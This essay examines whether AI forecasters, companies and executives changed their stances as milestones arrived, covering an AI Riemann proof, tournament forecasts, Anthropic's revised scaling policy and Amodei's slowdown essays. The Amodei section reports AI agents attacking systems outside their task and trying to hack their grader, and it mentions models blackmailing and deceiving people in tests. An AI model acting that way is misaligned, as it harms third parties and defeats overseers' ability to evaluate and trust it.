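*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had explained the prediction further before any of these results. It counts the tools people use, including AI, as part of human ability, so better AI can improve human forecasts as well as AI ones. Its main argument is that massive computation gives a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting, because trained teams with fairly simple tools can already get almost everything there is to get out of the available data, and the remaining error is irreducible.

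The argument about data makes a claim that could turn out false. The point about tools weakens that claim, because a team that may consult the AI can copy its answer and tie, so AI working alone could hardly ever beat the team by much. The original wording, "simple automated tools", leaves much more room for the claim to fail. A usable version might say that a leading AI's average squared error will be at least 10% lower than that of a team of five superforecasters without language models, over 200 geopolitical questions that close by the end of 2027.

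Narayanan gave his lecture in Seoul on 9 July 2026, about a month after the persuasion study, and his position had not visibly changed. He said that the normal-technology framework was correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, such as recursive self-improvement. He added that a surprising number of tasks resemble predicting the weather a year ahead, because they have inherent limits and people have nearly reached them. Even if a company achieved recursive self-improvement within a year, he argued, superintelligence would not follow automatically. A cancer treatment, for example, would still need trials that can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

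None of this is inconsistent, since Narayanan and Kapoor had never said what they would do if either prediction failed. But Narayanan's "unless and until" was soon tested when Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. Narayanan had pointed out that people use the term loosely, so nobody can say whether Amodei was describing the discontinuity Narayanan meant.

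### What counts as discovering science independently

In the same lecture, Narayanan said language models seemed "nowhere close" to seeing surprising links between distant fields the way scientists sometimes do. Four months later, Alpöge described a proof that began by combining "two quite different ideas".

In late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* forecasters made a related prediction in a joint essay in Asterisk. They expected that the world would probably look much the same in early 2029, and that AIs would "not be able to independently discover new science". By November 2026 this already looked doubtful. On 6 October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). The Riemann proof came six weeks later.

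Alpöge's account of who did what, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives a different verdict for each meaning of "independently".

| What "independently" might require | Does the Riemann proof qualify? |
|---|---|
| The AI supplies most of the decisive ideas | Probably. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" |
| Nobody contributes a mathematical idea after posing the problem | No. Alpöge had them combining the two ideas and guided Claude to the right setting |
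| The AI also chooses the question | No. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859 |

The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said after an earlier announcement that the company's model wasn't "building new branches of mathematics". He had the third meaning in mind. By that standard, most working mathematicians have never discovered anything independently either.

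The rest of the essay supports the second meaning. It predicted that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, and its sentence about science added that companies would still employ people to do most things. The prediction about science is therefore probably about a machine that does science without a scientist working alongside it. The Riemann proof comes close to this but isn't a clear case, and in STABL's tests expert reviewers rejected AI agents' open-ended research papers, which is evidence against AI having reached this point. A reader could also object that mathematics isn't science. The prediction has more than two years to run, so a firm verdict now would be premature.

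If the prediction does fail, that will be some evidence for the *AI 2027* forecasters' view, even though both sides made it, because the forecasters wrote that they agreed "only barely". Suppose they gave the prediction a 55% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 95% (neither side published a figure). A failure would then be nine times as likely on the forecasters' view, 45% against 5%. Each side should have published its own probability. They should also have specified together what help people may give, for instance that people may choose the problem and pay for the computers but may not supply any idea that the result depends on.

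### The 2022 tournament's AI forecasts

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which four months of debate moved neither side, also asked 169 participants about the near future. By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the results. Four questions were about AI. Three of these were about scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The last column shows the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

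| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The wording was enough to settle all four, because a published score is hard to dispute. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

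Language models improved faster than expected, which explains all four outcomes, so the outcomes clearly aren't independent. If they were, their ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. Because they share a cause, the combined ratio may be nearer 4 than 65.

The experts' optimism may also have been lucky. On green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million. These were not the same experts who forecast AI progress, but a general habit of expecting fast progress would produce the same pattern. Over all the questions that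 had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-term questions with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. This cautions against using either side's forecasting record as a reason to trust its estimates of extinction risk. But most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so the result doesn't settle whether the people who were right about AI's progress are also right about its dangers, or whether a superforecaster who badly underestimated that progress should now worry more about extinction.

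Nobody had tied a stance to these four outcomes, since the tournament's questions were about risks rather than policy. One question due in 2030 would be a better basis for a promise, because it has a named judge and a date. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Someone who shares the superforecasters' view could promise now to reconsider their stance if Bostrom says yes, although that would be too late if the shortest timelines are right.

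### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of what it calls if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards aren't ready in time.

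One of these commitments worked. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. Then, on 24 February 2026, it released a third version of the policy without the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had chosen to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", so by its own account it revised the commitment before the event meant to trigger it.

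The company gave three reasons: it had found the capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The first reason is directly relevant to anyone writing a mind-change condition. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but such trials take so long that stronger models are released before the results are available.

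This also makes it hard to be sure that no trigger was reached. Anthropic says that in some cases its models had clearly approached a threshold, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed it. Outsiders had to rely on the company's judgment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that declaring a model had crossed a line would have required very costly safeguards or even a halt, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A sceptic who has promised to back a treaty if some event happens has the same incentive to decide that it hasn't happened.

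Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also found that Anthropic had changed its threshold for AI that does AI research. The old policy set the first threshold at a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company would then have had to develop a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new, higher threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Passing it no longer commits the company to producing such a case.

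Many outsiders who follow Anthropic think it broke its word, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They note that a footnote had always contained an escape clause, which from the second version onward let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had never thought a pause likely, and prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

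That argument is respectable, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. People had trusted the promise to hold in exactly the situation where keeping it would hurt the company. Anthropic has kept revising the policy since, and its own list shows three more versions by the end of May 2026.

A mind-change condition has the same weakness, because its author can withdraw it as the event approaches. None of the four standards addresses this. One remedy is to say at the start how revisions will work, for example that the old condition stays in force for a year after a new one appears. That rule would have kept Anthropic's promise in force until February 2027.

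### Amodei and the call to slow down

A month before the revision, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. He wrote that there was a decent chance that "much more significant action" would eventually be needed, but that this would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and enough knowledge of the danger to write rules for it. Until then he wanted limited rules. He called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could enforce an agreement. He added in a footnote that the lines his company drew in its own policy often turned out to be "silly in retrospect".

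Employees made the first big public move. In July, more than a thousand people at AI companies asked the US government, in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports 1,134 signatories on 28 July, and the letter's website later listed 1,171. They include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked only for the option to slow down, which is close to the modest first step that a sceptic could promise to take after an early warning sign.

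The letter is weak evidence of changed minds, because nobody recorded what the signatories thought before. But in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Stephanie Chan writes that for years progress has surprised her every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions". If the surprises are nearly always in the same direction, as she implies, her forecasts have been consistently too low, and she should raise them by more than the latest news alone would justify.

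On 12 September, Amodei himself called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

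| What Amodei wrote in January | What he offered in September | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger action needs evidence of imminent, concrete danger | A real incident, and a worse one possible within a year | Yes |
| The danger must be specific enough to write rules about | Independent evaluators inside each company, and limits on the pace of unchecked progress | Largely |
| Rivals in authoritarian countries would not stop, and nobody could make them | An attempt to coordinate with those governments "to the extent this is possible" | No |

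Amodei came closer than anyone else in either year to stating a condition, seeing it met and acting on it. He said what kind of evidence would justify stronger measures, and he asked for them when he thought he had it. But he had set no threshold and was the only judge, which makes the match less impressive. By January, AI models had already blackmailed and deceived people in tests, as he mentions in the same essay, and he could have called that evidence concrete.

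His first reason should also have moved him less than the second. In January he wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work and might be only one or two years from building its successor alone. Someone who expects an acceleration has mostly taken it into account before it comes. Either the acceleration came faster than he expected, which he doesn't quite say, or he had left part of the January forecast out of his policy.

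The third row matters most for a treaty. His objection in January was about feasibility, and neither of his reasons in September makes China more likely to comply. He had come to think a delay would achieve more. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have been pointless, because researchers could not have learned anything about alignment from such weak models, and compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, the models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had raised his estimate of what a limit would avert, which lowers the reversal threshold.

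How far he moved is debatable. In January he had already accepted a "slight moderation" of the pace, in which democracies would gain a few years over their rivals through export controls on chips and use some of that lead for safety. In September he still wanted to keep America's lead. But an extra year or two is more than a slight moderation for someone who thinks very powerful AI may be one or two years away.

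He still does not advocate a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think AI couldn't be built safely, but he named no observation, date or outside judge that would settle the question. Anthropic had withdrawn a more detailed promise nine months earlier. It could make the new one usable by saying which findings from the evaluators now working inside the company would lead it to stop.

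Evidence may not have been the only influence on him. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that an Anthropic employee had quit over safety days before the September essay. Amodei also took the essay's central phrase from the employees' letter, which his co-founder had signed. The participants in the 2023 study expected to learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds, and the same may have been true of Amodei.

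### A few cases, picked with hindsight

Four tests of AI's abilities, one rewritten promise, one letter and one executive are too few to show how people usually respond, and the sample is biased because these cases became famous. Suppose people had named twenty independent warning signs, each with a 10% chance of appearing by the end of 2026. The chance of at least one appearing would be 88%, and any that did would look prophetic afterwards. Yudkowsky may be right that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people named most often, but nobody kept a list to check his claim against.

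Public statements also aren't the same as beliefs. As a chief executive, Amodei speaks to regulators, customers and his own staff as well as to critics, and he could have been privately convinced long before September or could still have doubts. Other people's silence is even weaker evidence. Observers can't distinguish a sceptic who was badly shaken by the Riemann proof but kept quiet from one who was unmoved, and people whose stance hasn't changed seldom write an essay to say so.
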